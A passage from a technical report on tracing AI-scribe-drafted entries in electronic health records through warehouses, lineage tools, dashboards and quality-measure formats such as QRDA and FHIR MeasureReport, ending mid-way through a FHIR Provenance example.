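A rule that keeps only the newest entry makes the diagnosis appear to date from after the scribe's arrival, while one that keeps only the oldest hides the scribe's entry. Either rule works for counting patients, but an analyst can no longer see that this patient would have counted without the scribe.

Many dashboard tables keep only the latest value. In this example, an automatic monitor sends a second reading at 10:20 on the same day.

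| Latest value | Time | Reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10:05 | 144/86 | Scribe drafted, nurse filed |
| Before | 10:20 | 138/92 | Automatic monitor |
| After | 10:20 | 138/92 | Automatic monitor |

As in the earlier example, CMS165 takes 138/86 as the day's result and counts the patient as controlled. The dashboard table shows 138/92, which is too high to count as controlled. An analyst who checks that table would see only an independent reading, although the official result depends on the 86 that the scribe drafted.

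Merging billing data with clinical data can make one AI output look like two separate pieces of evidence:

| Billing merge | Diagnosis | Where it was | Who or what chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Essential hypertension | Problem list | Physician, from the scribe's suggestion |
| Before | Essential hypertension | Bill for the visit | Coding software, with a coder's approval |
| After | Essential hypertension | Combined diagnosis table | Not stored |

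The coding software may have found the diagnosis in the note that the scribe drafted, so the two entries may not be independent evidence of it. Mount Sinai's Caboodle also includes claims data from other organizations, so a code that an AI tool suggested at an unrelated clinic could end up in the hospital's warehouse.

The last step is often to collapse everything into a yes/no flag, which is quick to query and easy to display.

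| Yes/no flag | Contents |
|---|---|
| Before | Typed diagnosis from 2021, accepted suggestion from 2027, billing code from 2027 |
| After | Hypertension: yes |

The flag is the same whether one or three entries support it, and whether a person or a tool wrote them. It also omits the dates that determine whether the patient belongs in the measure for a given year.

### OMOP's column for origin

OMOP has a column for the origin of each record. It contains a type concept, which is a code for a source such as an EHR problem list, an insurance claim or a patient's own report. HL7's *Coded Field Mapping Principles*, part of a draft of the guide's next version, gives a partial list of these codes, and none of the listed codes refers to AI. The published maps fill the column with the code for "EHR" every time.

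The codes do not clearly separate people from devices either. On the forum of OHDSI, the community that maintains OMOP, a user in the thread *Type concept conventions* counted about 80 type concepts but could not tell which one suited data from wearable devices. In the thread *Concept Type consolidation*, another user asked whether a reading from a monitor or ventilator should also count as plain "EHR".

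Under HL7's draft, a hospital could not use its own type concept for AI-drafted entries, because the type column accepts only standard concepts, although local codes numbered from two billion upwards are allowed elsewhere. The hospital would need an extra column or a separate table. *Best Practices for Coupling OMOP with Machine Learning Metadata*, from Emory University, describes a similar discussion about where to store a model's predictions and version, which the standard tables have no place for.

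Keeping a link to the original entry would be simpler. HL7's *Conformance Statements*, from the same draft, recommends a path from each warehouse record back to the FHIR resource that produced it. A table of matching identifiers can provide that path if the hospital stores it outside the OMOP tables and controls access to it separately. An analyst could then trace the 144 in the warehouse to the original Observation and look there for an AI label, or search the EHR's audit log. The draft would also require hospitals to document what the conversion loses, and that documentation would be a sensible place to state that authorship is missing.

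### Mapping failures and billing data

The National Quality Forum's *Technical Expert Panel on Electronic Health Record Data Quality Best Practices* (2020) reports that few EHR systems could fully automate eCQM specifications. It adds that hospitals customize their EHRs for their users, so extracts differ even when hospitals follow the same data standards.

Memorial Hermann, a Texas health system, found that this can badly distort a score. Siwicki's *Getting to accurate electronic clinical quality measures can be a challenge* recounts a 2020 conference talk by Joseph Kunisch, who directed the health system's work on quality data. The measure tracked blood clots that patients develop in large veins while in the hospital. Patients who arrive with a clot should not count against the hospital, but the measure excluded them only if the EHR held a coded diagnosis within the first 24 hours. Radiologists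 dictated their findings in a separate system, which sent the EHR a text report. A person reading the report could see that the clot was already there, but the measure could not use the text.

Kunisch's team asked physicians to enter the diagnosis themselves, and they agreed, but the reports still did not identify the patients. When physicians searched for the diagnosis, most picked the option at the top of the list, which did not map to any code in the measure's value set. The team then pulled about 3,800 cases with the correct billing codes. The eCQM had recognized none of the clots as present on admission. It would have attributed 96 percent of the cases to the hospitals, while chart review attributed less than 2 percent to them.

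These numbers come from one health system's talk, but any hospital can check for the same fault by comparing its most popular search results with the value set. An AI tool that read the radiology reports and promptly proposed a code from the value set could also have fixed much of the fault, and might have lowered the figure from 96 percent to nearly 2 percent without any change in care. The new score would be far more accurate. The diagnosis would also become AI-writable, and the map would need to record the date of the change, or someone will later mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

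Memorial Hermann's billing coders already had the right answer because they used all the documentation and marked which conditions were present on admission. ACO Health Solutions asked the official help desk whether billing data may help define the eCQM population for four measures, including CMS165. According to the answer in ONC's *Use of EHR Billing Data for Identifying Eligible Patients in eCQM Reporting*, CMS does not prescribe where the data comes from, as long as it is structured and fits the measure's intent. The answer also quotes the Quality Data Model, which lists claims data among the places where diagnoses may be found, and advises the organization to check with its clinicians that the billing data accurately reflects how they document.

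A clinic that accepts this invitation should add a second source to the diagnosis row of its map. Even if it turns off every AI suggestion in the problem list, the coding software in its billing office could still put AI-written diagnoses in its denominator.

### What lineage software records

Lineage software records the jobs that move and transform data. At the level of tables, it might record that last night's job read Clarity's flowsheet table and wrote the warehouse's measurement table. If a job had several inputs and outputs, programs using these records had to treat every input as a source of every output. OpenLineage's *Explicit lineage* proposed a way for the software to record which inputs contributed to which outputs.

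Column-level lineage is more precise. OpenLineage gives each link between columns a subtype in addition to marking it direct or indirect. The links behind two columns of a blood pressure dashboard might look like this:

| Dashboard column | Input column | How the query uses it | Type and subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day's systolic | Systolic value | Takes the lowest of the day | Direct, aggregation |
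| Controlled? | Day's systolic | Tests whether it is below 140 | Indirect, conditional |
| Controlled? | Diagnosis code | Keeps patients with hypertension | Indirect, filter |
| Controlled? | Patient number | Matches diagnoses to readings | Indirect, join |

An analyst who takes "indirect" to mean AI-influenced could misread the second row. OpenLineage classes the link as indirect because the query only tests the number and then writes "yes" or "no". That result is still AI-writable on the lineage map because the step is only a calculation.

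Neither level of lineage shows which entries came from AI. In the earlier example, a scribe drafted 300 of 1,000 blood pressures, but all 1,000 pass through the same columns and job. The lineage record would be identical if the scribe had drafted none or all of them. OpenLineage can also store a table's owner, its structure and statistics about its quality, but these too describe tables and columns. If the hospital adds a column that marks AI-drafted rows, the software can show where that column goes but cannot fill in the marks.

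Automatic lineage also tends to start too late. The scribe writes to the chart before the nightly extraction begins, so no warehouse job reads from the scribe. OpenLineage's *Lineage Dataset Facet*, a newer format that supersedes the column-level one, can describe relationships that people have entered in a data catalog, and it accepts a job as a source. A hospital could use it to name the scribe as a source of the flowsheet column, but someone would have to keep that entry current by hand. By contrast, Emory's *Extract, Load, Transform (ELT)* describes a pipeline that regenerates its documentation for every table and column each time it runs.

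### Tracing single rows

Copying or transforming a database typically loses the information about where its contents came from, as Buneman, Khanna and Tan remarked in *Data Provenance* (2001). Their paper *Why and Where* (2001) introduced the distinction between why-provenance and where-provenance, which the laboratory order example illustrated earlier. Applying this distinction to single rows helps show whether a patient's place in a measure depends on an AI tool.

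Take the two diagnoses from before the removal of duplicates, and call them d1 and d2:

| Row | Patient | Diagnosis | How it entered the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 7 | Essential hypertension | Physician typed it in 2021 |
| d2 | 7 | Essential hypertension | Physician accepted the scribe's suggestion in 2027 |

A query asks which patients have hypertension:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT patient
FROM diagnoses
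WHERE diagnosis = 'Essential hypertension'
```

The result is one row, patient 7. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) defines a witness as a set of input rows that is enough to produce a given result row. Here d1 and d2 are each enough alone, so the why-provenance is the set of two witnesses, {{d1}, {d2}}. The where-provenance of the number 7 is the patient cell in both rows, because the query copied the number from there. A plain list of the contributing rows, {d1, d2}, would not show that the result needs only one of them.

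Real queries combine several tables, so it matters how they combine the rows. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) tag every input row and calculate a tag for every result. The query adds the tags when any one of the rows would be enough to produce the result, and multiplies them when it needs all of the rows together. The tags belong to a semiring, which is a set of values with addition and multiplication that follow the familiar rules but don't require subtraction.

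If the query also requires a blood pressure reading, b, the result for patient 7 gets this tag:

tag = (d1 + d2) × b

To test what the result depends on, an analyst replaces each row's tag with 1 to keep the row or 0 to remove it. Removing the scribe's diagnosis gives (1 + 0) × 1 = 1, so the patient stays in the result. Removing the reading gives (1 + 1) × 0 = 0, so the patient drops out. Keeping every row gives (1 + 1) × 1 = 2, the number of ways to arrive at the result. Green and colleagues proved that substituting values in the finished tag gives the same answer as running the query again on data with those values. A hospital could therefore calculate the tags once and then test different exclusions, such as removing everything from this scribe before its June update.

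Their paper also shows why a list of contributing rows is not enough. In one example, two results have the same contributing rows, r and s. The first result can be derived from r alone or from r and s together, while the second can be derived from s alone or from both. If r is unreliable, only the first result becomes unreliable.

Tags can therefore separate patients like this one from those whose only diagnosis came from the scribe, which the lineage map cannot do.

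The 2007 rules cover selecting, combining and merging rows, but not subtracting one group from another, which quality measures do when they exclude patients. Removing an AI-drafted hospice order puts a patient back into the denominator, and a tag made only of sums and products cannot express that. Choosing the latest reading causes a similar problem because it depends on there being no later reading. For these parts of a measure, an analyst has to rerun the logic without the suspect rows.

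Provenance can also depend on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues give two queries that always return the same rows but have different why-provenance, because one needlessly compares the table with itself. Both queries have the same smallest witnesses, so those are the ones to store.

Ordinary warehouses do not calculate any of this by default. Even with one that did, an analyst could trace back only as far as d2 and would need information from the EHR to establish that d2 began as a scribe's suggestion.

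### How dashboards differ from official scores

Hospitals' internal dashboards show estimated quality measure scores throughout the year, before the official results are available, usually with a list of patients who need attention. The estimate and the official score often have the same name, but they can differ in their logic, timing and the patients they include.

The official calculation runs a particular version of the measure's CQL. A dashboard may use a shorter query that an analyst wrote in SQL, perhaps with last year's value sets or without the rarer exclusions. The table of latest values shown earlier is a typical shortcut, and it reclassifies patient 7 from controlled to uncontrolled without any error in the data.

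Timing can also make a dashboard's results differ from the measure's. CMS165 covers a calendar year and uses each patient's age at the end of it, whereas a dashboard may show the past 12 months and today's age. A dashboard that runs on Caboodle may be a day behind the chart, and one that runs on a monthly OMOP load may be several weeks behind. If staff correct a scribe's error in the chart, both dashboards will keep showing the wrong value for a while.

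The patient lists differ because they serve different purposes. A clinic usually wants to see its current patients, grouped by the clinician responsible for them. The measure includes anyone with a qualifying visit and a diagnosis, even a patient who came once in January and then moved away.

The dashboard and the official calculation can produce similar rates despite these differences. Suppose the official calculation finds 200 patients with hypertension, of whom 130 have controlled blood pressure, a rate of 65 percent. The clinic's dashboard leaves out 12 patients who have no current clinician there, including 4 whose blood pressure is controlled. Because it uses the latest reading, it also counts 5 other patients with controlled blood pressure as uncontrolled. Its rate is 121/188, or 64.4 percent, which is close to the official rate even though the dashboard has omitted or misclassified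 17 patients. A hospital checking its dashboard should compare the lists of patients as well as the totals.

The lineage map needs separate rows for the two destinations because an AI tool can affect one and not the other. For patient 7, the scribe's value of 86 determines the official result but does not affect the dashboard.

### When the dashboard changes the record

Dashboards also influence what is later written in the chart. Suppose the clinic connects its dashboard to an AI outreach tool that messages patients whose blood pressure seems too high and records their answers in the chart. Patient 7 would get a message because of the dashboard's shortcut.

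| Date | Event | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Monitor sends 138/92 | Clinic visit |
| March 4 | Dashboard lists the patient as uncontrolled | Reading of March 3 |
| March 5 | AI tool asks for a home reading | Dashboard of March 4 |
| March 6 | AI tool enters the patient's reply, 132/78 | Message of March 5 |
| March 7 | Dashboard lists the patient as controlled | Reading of March 6 |

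Without dates, the map would show a loop in which blood pressures feed the dashboard, the dashboard triggers messages, and messages produce blood pressures. Anyone who followed it would conclude that an AI tool had influenced every reading. Dates turn the loop into a chain in which each event depends only on earlier ones. The outreach tool wrote the March 6 reading but cannot have affected the March 3 reading. If the patient had instead come back for another monitor reading, that reading would be AI-influenced because the message prompted it, but the first monitor reading would still be independent.

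The loop can also bias the rate by correcting errors in only one direction. Suppose that 130 of the clinic's 200 patients really have controlled blood pressure. The scribe's mistakes make 10 of them look uncontrolled, and make 10 patients with high blood pressure look controlled. These errors cancel out, so the dashboard shows the correct rate of 65 percent. The clinic then calls back the patients who look uncontrolled for another reading, which corrects the first 10 mistakes. Nobody contacts the 10 patients whose high blood pressure was missed, although they need treatment, because their records show that it is controlled. The clinic now counts 140 patients as controlled, or 70 percent, even if nobody's blood pressure has changed.

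The outreach tool in this example works perfectly. A nurse who phoned everyone on the same list would produce the same bias, and the new readings would still be AI-influenced because an AI-written value helped decide who was on the list.

Documentation prompts create a similar loop. Hospitals redesigned their records around measures before they had AI scribes. Memorial Hermann, for example, added a pop-up form to its emergency orders for suspected stroke because another eCQM needed the time the patient was last free of symptoms, which physicians had been recording only as text. An AI tool can make such prompts much more selective. It might look for patients who lower the clinic's rate and suggest diagnoses, such as frailty, that would exclude them from the measure. Even if each suggestion were clinically correct, the score would rise because nobody looked as hard for the same diagnoses in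 patients whose blood pressure was controlled.

To detect this, an analyst needs to know when someone entered a diagnosis, and the date of onset can be misleading. If a dashboard prompt in March 2027 leads a physician to add hypertension with an onset in 2019, the warehouse shows a diagnosis that seems to predate the prompt by eight years. HL7's notes on converting diagnoses say that OMOP has no standard field for the recording date, and suggest storing it in an added column or a separate audit table.

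For an element in such a loop, the map should therefore show where to find four times: when the reading or illness occurred, when someone recorded it, when the warehouse loaded it, and when a dashboard or tool acted on it. HL7's draft requires the conversion software to log the time of every load. The time of the prompt is the hardest to recover, because many dashboards overwrite yesterday's list with today's. A clinic that saves each list before sending messages can later tell which readings followed a prompt.

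## What QRDA files and FHIR measure reports keep and drop

When CMS receives a hospital's data, it cannot open the chart or search the audit log, so it can learn who or what wrote an entry only from the report. Hospitals send QRDA I files, clinicians can send QRDA III totals, and a move to FHIR would replace both with MeasureReports.

Patient 7's hypertension diagnosis is a good test of these formats. An AI scribe suggested the diagnosis on March 3, 2027, with a 2019 onset, and a physician accepted it. Suppose a hospital measure uses the diagnosis and the hospital's warehouse, unlike those described above, kept the full history of how it entered the chart.

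### The contents of a QRDA I file

The CMS (2026) guide for hospitals' 2027 data, issued in May, describes an XML document with a header and three sections. The header contains the patient's hospital ID, name, address, date of birth, sex, race and ethnicity, as well as the hospital's CMS certification number and the name of the program that will receive the data.

The header also contains a CMS EHR Certification ID, which represents the hospital's whole suite of certified products. Two hospitals with the same suite have the same ID, and every hospital needs a new one each year, even if its software stays the same. The ID does not link any entry to a product, and buying an uncertified AI scribe would not change what the ID represents.

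One section in the body of the file gives the dates of the reporting period. The measure section lists each eCQM by an identifier specific to one version of the measure, so CMS knows which logic to run. The patient data section holds the diagnoses, medications, results and other entries that the logic needs, plus the patient's type of insurance. CMS tells hospitals to follow HL7's "smoking gun" philosophy, which means sending the evidence that decides whether the patient met the measure's criteria instead of the whole chart.

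An entry can also report that something did not happen. If a patient declines a drug, the file can list the drug as "not done" and give the refusal as the reason. When the measure defines the drug by a value set, the hospital must send the value set's identifier instead of a specific drug code. Suppose an AI scribe hears "I'd rather skip the injection" and drafts a refusal, which a nurse files. CMS would receive a report that the patient refused every drug in the set, though the patient may have objected only to the needle. In many measures, a refusal like this counts as an exception.

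QRDA I files also carry vital signs and laboratory values for two hybrid measures, which combine EHR data with insurance claims to compare hospitals' readmissions and deaths. The EHR data includes heart rate, temperature and systolic blood pressure, which nurses chart in flowsheets. A scribe that fills flowsheets can therefore affect these measures, even though their outcomes come from claims.

### Whether an entry can name its author

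A QRDA I entry can name an author, but CMS does not require it to. The CMS guide adopts HL7's rules for individual entries from release 5.3 of the QRDA I standard. The previous release (HL7, 2020) describes how authorship works, but release 5.3 updated some of the entry types, so details may differ.

In the 2020 release, a diagnosis may have an author element, but its purpose is to record when someone entered the diagnosis in the software. The time is compulsory if the element is present. The author's identifier must be there too, but the hospital may leave it empty and give a reason code. Patient 7's diagnosis could look like this, with template numbers and code systems omitted:

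```xml
<observation>
  <id root="entry-d2"/>
  <effectiveTime>
    <low value="20190101"/>
  </effectiveTime>
  <value displayName="Essential hypertension"/>
  <author>
    <time value="202703031022"/>
    <assignedAuthor>
      <id nullFlavor="NA"/>
    </assignedAuthor>
  </author>
</observation>
```

The empty identifier follows HL7's example. The code "NA" means "not applicable", and the CMS guide gives the example of a man's last menstrual period. Taken literally, the code means the diagnosis could not have had an author.

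Ordinary clinical documents use a fuller author element with room for a name, a profession and an organization. HL7 forbids that element in a QRDA diagnosis. A hospital may instead add a "recorder", who can be a practitioner, an organization, the patient or someone who helps care for the patient, but not software. The diagnosis template is open, so a vendor could add an element for the scribe without violating it, but a recipient would have no reason to look for one.

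The rules for the time of entry also vary by the kind of data. Orders must include it, so a hospice order that a scribe drafted and a physician signed will show when it entered the system. The time is optional for diagnoses, physical exams, procedures and laboratory results. For a device in use on a patient, the standard calls for the time of recording only if the record lacks the time its use began. An analyst comparing entries from before and after a scribe's arrival could not rely on these files for entry dates.

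The word "device" can also mislead, because device entries in QRDA I describe equipment that treats or monitors the patient, such as a pacemaker. Searching the file for devices would therefore not find the AI scribe.

Under the general rules for clinical documents, an entry without its own author inherits the author named in the document's header. That author is responsible for the whole file and may be the hospital or its reporting software. A recipient who applied this rule to patient 7's file could conclude that the export software had diagnosed hypertension. It would be safer to treat the author of such an entry as unknown.

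For patient 7, a valid file could contain only the diagnosis and its dates. The standard also provides for naming the physician as recorder and giving the time of acceptance, but even a file with both would not mention the scribe. HL7 defines a diagnosis as "a practitioner's identification of a patient's disease, illness, injury, or condition", so a suggested diagnosis that software accepted automatically would reach CMS in an entry type that implies a practitioner's judgment.

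### What CMS checks before accepting a file

CMS's validation rules test whether its system can identify and process the file. CMS rejects a file if the XML is malformed, if the discharge date is missing or in the future, or if the patient was discharged before being admitted. It checks that the hospital's number exists, that the vendor has permission to submit for that hospital, and that the EHR Certification ID has 15 characters and begins with "2027C". The file must use a measure version valid for the period and be no larger than 10 megabytes.

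None of these rules concerns who wrote an entry or what part AI played in it. They would reject the file if a typing error put the discharge date in the future, but not if the scribe had invented patient 7's hypertension.

CMS can also accept a file without using all of its contents. If the export software uses an outdated template for an entry, the system ignores that entry, which could lead to unexpected results, according to the guide. A laboratory value in the wrong unit may fail the measure's test. If CMS's result differs from the hospital's, an analyst should rule out these faults before attributing the difference to an AI tool.

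A hospital that finds an error can send a new file, which overwrites the old one if five identifiers match: the hospital, the program, the patient, the submitter and the reporting period. The new file must contain all of the patient's data for the period, not just the corrections. If the hospital discovers in January 2028 that the scribe misheard a value and resubmits, the active file will show the right value, with nothing to mark it as a correction. Only the hospital can later count how many of its AI-drafted entries needed correcting, and only if it keeps the replaced files.

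There are reasonable arguments for leaving authors out. A measure depends on whether the patient had hypertension, so a correct diagnosis should count whoever or whatever proposed it. Sending staff names to CMS would also compromise privacy and add little to the calculation. But a simple marker for entries that AI drafted would not identify anyone, and it would let CMS compare hospitals' scores with and without those entries.

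### QRDA III and the loss of patients

A QRDA III report contains neither individual patients' data nor a record of who entered it. In its guide to clinicians' 2026 data, CMS (2025) describes the format as an aggregate report with calculated summary data for a population of patients. The clinic's software runs the measure logic before submission, so CMS receives the results but not the entries behind them.

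For CMS165, the blood pressure measure, the core of a clinic's report might contain these figures:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Initial population | 230 |
| Denominator | 230 |
| Denominator exclusions | 30 |
| Numerator | 130 |
| Performance rate | 130 / (230 − 30) = 0.65 |

The report can also break the counts down by characteristics such as sex and insurance. It identifies the clinician or practice whose performance it describes, but they may not have written the entries. The counts would be the same whether people had made every entry or an AI scribe had drafted all the readings and suggested all 30 frailty codes that excluded patients.

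A corrected report can look the same as the one it replaces. Suppose the clinic reviews the scribe's recordings and finds 12 wrong readings. Correcting them moves six patients out of the numerator and six others into it. Both reports show 130 of 200 patients with controlled blood pressure, although the first misclassified 12 patients. Anyone examining AI's effect on a QRDA III score therefore needs the clinic's own patient-level data.

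### Tracing records through an individual MeasureReport

HL7's *DEQM Individual MeasureReport Profile* (2021) compares its report on a single patient to a QRDA I file. DEQM, or Data Exchange for Quality Measures, is the guide to how organizations send measure data in FHIR. The report states which populations the patient belongs to. A Bundle, which is a package of FHIR resources, contains the report and the records that the software used in the calculation.

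The report lists those records in an element called `evaluatedResource`. Each item can have a criteria reference, which identifies the part of the measure that caused the software to include the record. For patient 7, a report on CMS165 might contain the following, with short names in place of web addresses:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "MeasureReport",
  "type": "individual",
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/7" },
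  "evaluatedResource": [
    {
      "reference": "Condition/typed-2021",
      "extension": [{
        "url": "criteriaReference",
        "valueString": "initial-population"
      }]
    },
    {
      "reference": "Condition/suggested-2027",
      "extension": [{
        "url": "criteriaReference",
        "valueString": "initial-population"
      }]
    },
    {
      "reference": "Observation/scribe-144-86",
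      "extension": [{
        "url": "criteriaReference",
        "valueString": "numerator"
      }]
    },
    {
      "reference": "Observation/monitor-138-92",
      "extension": [{
        "url": "criteriaReference",
        "valueString": "numerator"
      }]
    }
  ]
}
```

This is far more useful for tracing than a QRDA I file, because the report connects each record to a population. A QRDA I file lists the diagnosis and the readings without that connection, so a recipient has to run the logic to find out how each one affected the result. With the report, an analyst could start with everyone in the numerator, follow the links to their blood pressure readings, and check how many of those came from the scribe.

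HL7's *DEQM Criteria Reference Extension* marks the guide's own version of the extension as deprecated and directs developers to its replacement, `cqf-criteriaReference`. A hospital that writes software to read these links will probably encounter both names for a while.

The list can be empty even in a valid report, because HL7 requires software to support the element but sets the minimum number of records at zero. A complete list shows which records the software used but not how the result depends on them. Patient 7 needs only one of the two diagnoses to enter the initial population but both readings to enter the numerator, and the report lists each pair in the same way. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to rerun the logic without the scribe's entries.

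The FHIR measure report has fields for the organization that produced it, its vendor, the EHR Certification ID and the software. As in QRDA, these fields describe the report, not the chart entries. The software field may name a calculation engine, but that doesn't identify the engine as the author of the patient's diagnosis.

The Bundle's main advantage over QRDA I is that it can include the records themselves. A QRDA export has to rewrite each record in another format, whose rules leave little room for author information. A FHIR record can keep its author fields and any AI label, such as AIAST, if the hospital sends the original resource. If the hospital's software rebuilds the resource from a warehouse table that has lost the author, the report will still link to the record, but the record won't show who or what wrote it.

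### Subject-list and summary reports

A MeasureReport for a group of patients can take two forms. One of them, the subject list, does not allow `evaluatedResource` under version 4.0.0 of HL7's *Data Exchange For Quality Measures Implementation Guide* (2024). Instead, it links each population to a list of individual reports. A recipient who wants to know why 130 patients are in the numerator can open their individual reports and follow them to the records. Without access to those reports, the recipient can trace the numerator only as far as the list.

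A FHIR summary report, much like QRDA III, contains only the population counts and the score, so CMS could not find patient 7 or the scribe's reading in it.

HL7's *Resource MeasureReport*, from the working draft of FHIR's next release, states that the list of records is allowed only in individual reports, rather than group reports, so that the resource does not grow without limit. With four records per patient, a report on the clinic's 200 patients would need 800 references, which is manageable, but a health system with 50,000 hypertensive patients would need 200,000 for this one measure.

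The same draft includes a data-exchange report, which delivers records without a score so that the recipient can calculate it. The sender can mark each delivery as a snapshot, which replaces everything sent before, or as an incremental update, which contains only what is new or changed. Incremental updates would make it easier to see what a hospital corrected, if the recipient kept the earlier deliveries. A snapshot has the same drawback as a replacement QRDA file.

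### Authors in US Quality Core

If CMS adopts HL7's draft US Quality Core guide, recipients will have to look for authors inside each clinical record. *Provenance*, a page in the ballot version of the guide, says the guide relies on elements such as "author" and "performer" instead of separate Provenance resources. This follows the basic approach in US Core, and HL7 intends to change its approach if US Core does.

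The page lists the element that identifies the author in each type of record that lacks a US Core profile, and who or what can fill it. Some of these elements accept a device, which in FHIR can mean software:

| Type of record | Element | Can it name a device? |
|---|---|---|
| Medication order | Requester | Yes |
| Order for a test or service | Requester | Yes |
| Procedure | Performer | Yes |
| Immunization | Performer | Yes |
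| Adverse event | Recorder | No |
| Imaging study | Interpreter | No |
| Nutrition order | Orderer | No |

The imaging row is surprising because reading scans is one of the more established uses of AI in medicine. The guide does let a device be listed as the performer of an imaging series, but that role would fit a scanner acquiring images more naturally than a model interpreting them.

Even where a device is allowed, these elements mostly identify who ordered or carried out the care, not necessarily who wrote the record. If a surgeon operates and an AI scribe drafts the procedure entry, the surgeon is the performer, and naming the scribe would be false. A drug order has room for only one requester, the physician who signed it, so an order drafted by AI looks the same as one the physician typed.

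The page leaves diagnoses to US Core. In FHIR R4, the release that US Core uses, a Condition can name a recorder and an asserter, the person who vouches for the diagnosis. Neither element accepts a device. For patient 7, the physician belongs in both elements, because the physician recorded the diagnosis by accepting it and took responsibility for it. Both elements are then accurate, but the scribe's part is still missing.

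When a diagnosis is accepted automatically, the EHR has to either leave these elements empty or enter a person. An analyst can at least see that something is missing if the recorder is empty, but a physician's name would make the record look exactly like patient 7's.

A separate Provenance resource could name both the scribe and the physician, but US Quality Core's current approach does not depend on one. A hospital could therefore follow that approach fully and still send CMS nothing that indicates AI was involved.

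### Tracing a submitted file back to the chart

CMS cannot see the chart, but a hospital can combine the files it submits with its own records. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals and collects eCQM data from them, provides a tool that covers half of the path from chart to measure result. According to *eCQM Quality Improvement*, a help page for its submission platform, a hospital can open an accepted QRDA I file in a "Source Viewer and eCQM Logic Explorer" and see how the patient's data passed through the measure logic.

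The platform also charts how many episodes of care are in each population, and clicking on a bar brings up the files of the patients in it. A hospital worried about AI-suggested exclusions could click on the exclusions bar, open a few files and find the entry that excluded each patient. The chart subtracts exclusions and exceptions from the denominator it shows, so that number may be smaller than the denominator in a QRDA III report on the same patients.

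The Logic Explorer works from the contents of the file, so it can show that a diagnosis excluded a patient but not that a scribe suggested the diagnosis. The hospital itself has to trace the diagnosis back to its source, and the entry's ID is the best place to start. CMS uses these IDs to detect duplicates, but the hospital could also use them to find the original EHR entries if it stores a table that matches each ID to its entry. The hospital should create this table during the export, because some software may generate new IDs each time it runs.

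Replacing a file can also hide why a result changed. The Joint Commission's platform lets users review only the latest version of a patient's file. The Commission warns hospitals not to split a patient's data between files, because the last file processed becomes the active one and can change the hospital's rates. If an exclusion disappears between two uploads, the cause might be a corrected AI error or an incomplete second file. A hospital that has saved both versions can compare them.

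### The formats compared

The table below shows what a recipient can learn from each kind of report without access to the chart. "Transformation" covers everything that happened to the data between the original entry and the score. All the formats can identify the measure, but none requires a description of the mapping, merging and filtering done before the calculation.

| Format | Which patient? | Which entry? | Which author? | Was AI involved? | Which transformation? |
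|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRDA I | Yes | Yes, with an ID | Sometimes; CMS does not require it | No standard field | Measure version |
| QRDA III | No | No | No | No | Measure version and final counts |
| Individual MeasureReport | Yes | Yes, if the sender lists the records | If the record names one | Only if the record has a label or Provenance comes with it | Measure version; often the software and the population each record served |
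| Subject-list MeasureReport | Through the individual reports | Through the individual reports | Through the individual reports | Through the individual reports | Measure and final counts; more in the individual reports |
| Summary MeasureReport | No | No | No | No | Measure and final counts |

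## Recording AI involvement: FHIR labels, Provenance records and audit logs

A measure report can show that AI contributed to an entry only if a system has already marked the entry. HL7's guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* describes how software can add such marks to FHIR records. If an entry has no mark, a hospital can check its EHR's audit log, which lists what each user and program did in the chart. Patient 7's hypertension diagnosis, which an AI scribe suggested and a physician accepted, is again a useful test case.

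### The label on a whole record

The guide describes two levels of detail. The first is a label that shows AI had some part in the record. The second is a Provenance record, which can document what the AI system was and how people used it.

The label is the code AIAST, stored in the `meta.security` field, which is in the same place in every FHIR resource. Software can therefore find the label without a second query, whether it is reading a diagnosis or a blood pressure. Labels in this field often protect confidential data, but HL7 also counts a record's integrity, including its reliability and provenance, as part of security.

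Patient 7's diagnosis could look like this, with the web addresses of the code systems omitted:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Condition",
  "id": "suggested-2027",
  "meta": {
    "security": [{
      "code": "AIAST",
      "display": "Artificial Intelligence asserted"
    }]
  },
  "code": { "text": "Essential hypertension" },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/7" },
  "onsetDateTime": "2019",
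  "recordedDate": "2027-03-03",
  "recorder": { "reference": "Practitioner/physician" }
}
```

The recorder field correctly names the physician, and the label adds that AI was involved. The label does not indicate which scribe was used, how much it contributed or whether anyone reviewed the result. The diagnosis would carry the same label even if the scribe had supplied only the onset date.

A label on a blood pressure reading is just as broad. The scribe may have drafted the 144/86, or only a comment that the patient was sitting down. The measure uses the numbers but not the comment, so an analyst who treats every labeled reading as an AI-written value will overestimate AI's part in the score.

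HL7's vocabulary has another code, DICTAST, for data that came from dictation, possibly with AI's help. The guide omits this code, which is a problem for tools that fill flowsheets from a nurse's speech. Under the guide's rule, a reading that the scribe drafted should carry AIAST even if the nurse dictated the exact value. But a vendor could reasonably treat the same feature as dictation and use DICTAST. Two hospitals that use AI in the same way might then appear to use it to very different extents.

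### The label on one element

Suppose the physician chose the hypertension diagnosis and the scribe filled in only the date it began. The EHR can attach an inline label to that date. The diagnosis keeps AIAST at the top, along with a second code that tells software to look for labels further down. The date itself would look like this:

```json
{
  "onsetDateTime": "2019",
  "_onsetDateTime": {
    "extension": [{
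      "url": "inline-sec-label",
      "valueCoding": { "code": "AIAST" }
    }]
  }
}
```

FHIR puts extra information about a simple value, such as a date, in a companion field whose name begins with an underscore. HL7's example is a report in which AI supplied a coded conclusion of bloodstream infection.

Inline labels suit quality measures well because a measure uses only some parts of each record. CMS165 checks a diagnosis's code, dates and verification status. From a label on the onset date, an analyst would know that AI may have affected whether the diagnosis met the measure's timing requirement, but the analyst could safely ignore a label on a free-text comment. Inline labels are optional, however, and an EHR can add them only if it tracks which fields the scribe supplied.

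### The Provenance record

A Provenance record is a separate FHIR resource that points to the records it describes. For patient 7, a shortened version might contain:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [{ "reference": "Condition/suggested-2027" }],
  "occurredDateTime": "2027-03-03T10:20:00-08:00",
  "recorded": "2027-03-03T10:22:00-08:00",
  "reason": [{ "coding": [{ "code": "AIAST" }] }],
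  "agent": [
    {
      "type": { "text": "author" },
      "who": { "reference": "Device/scribe" }
    },
    {
      "type": { "text": "verifier" },
      "who": { "reference": "Practitioner/physician" }
    }
  ],
  "entity": [
    {
      "role": "derivation",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/prompt" }
    },
    {
      "role": "source",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/visit-transcript" }
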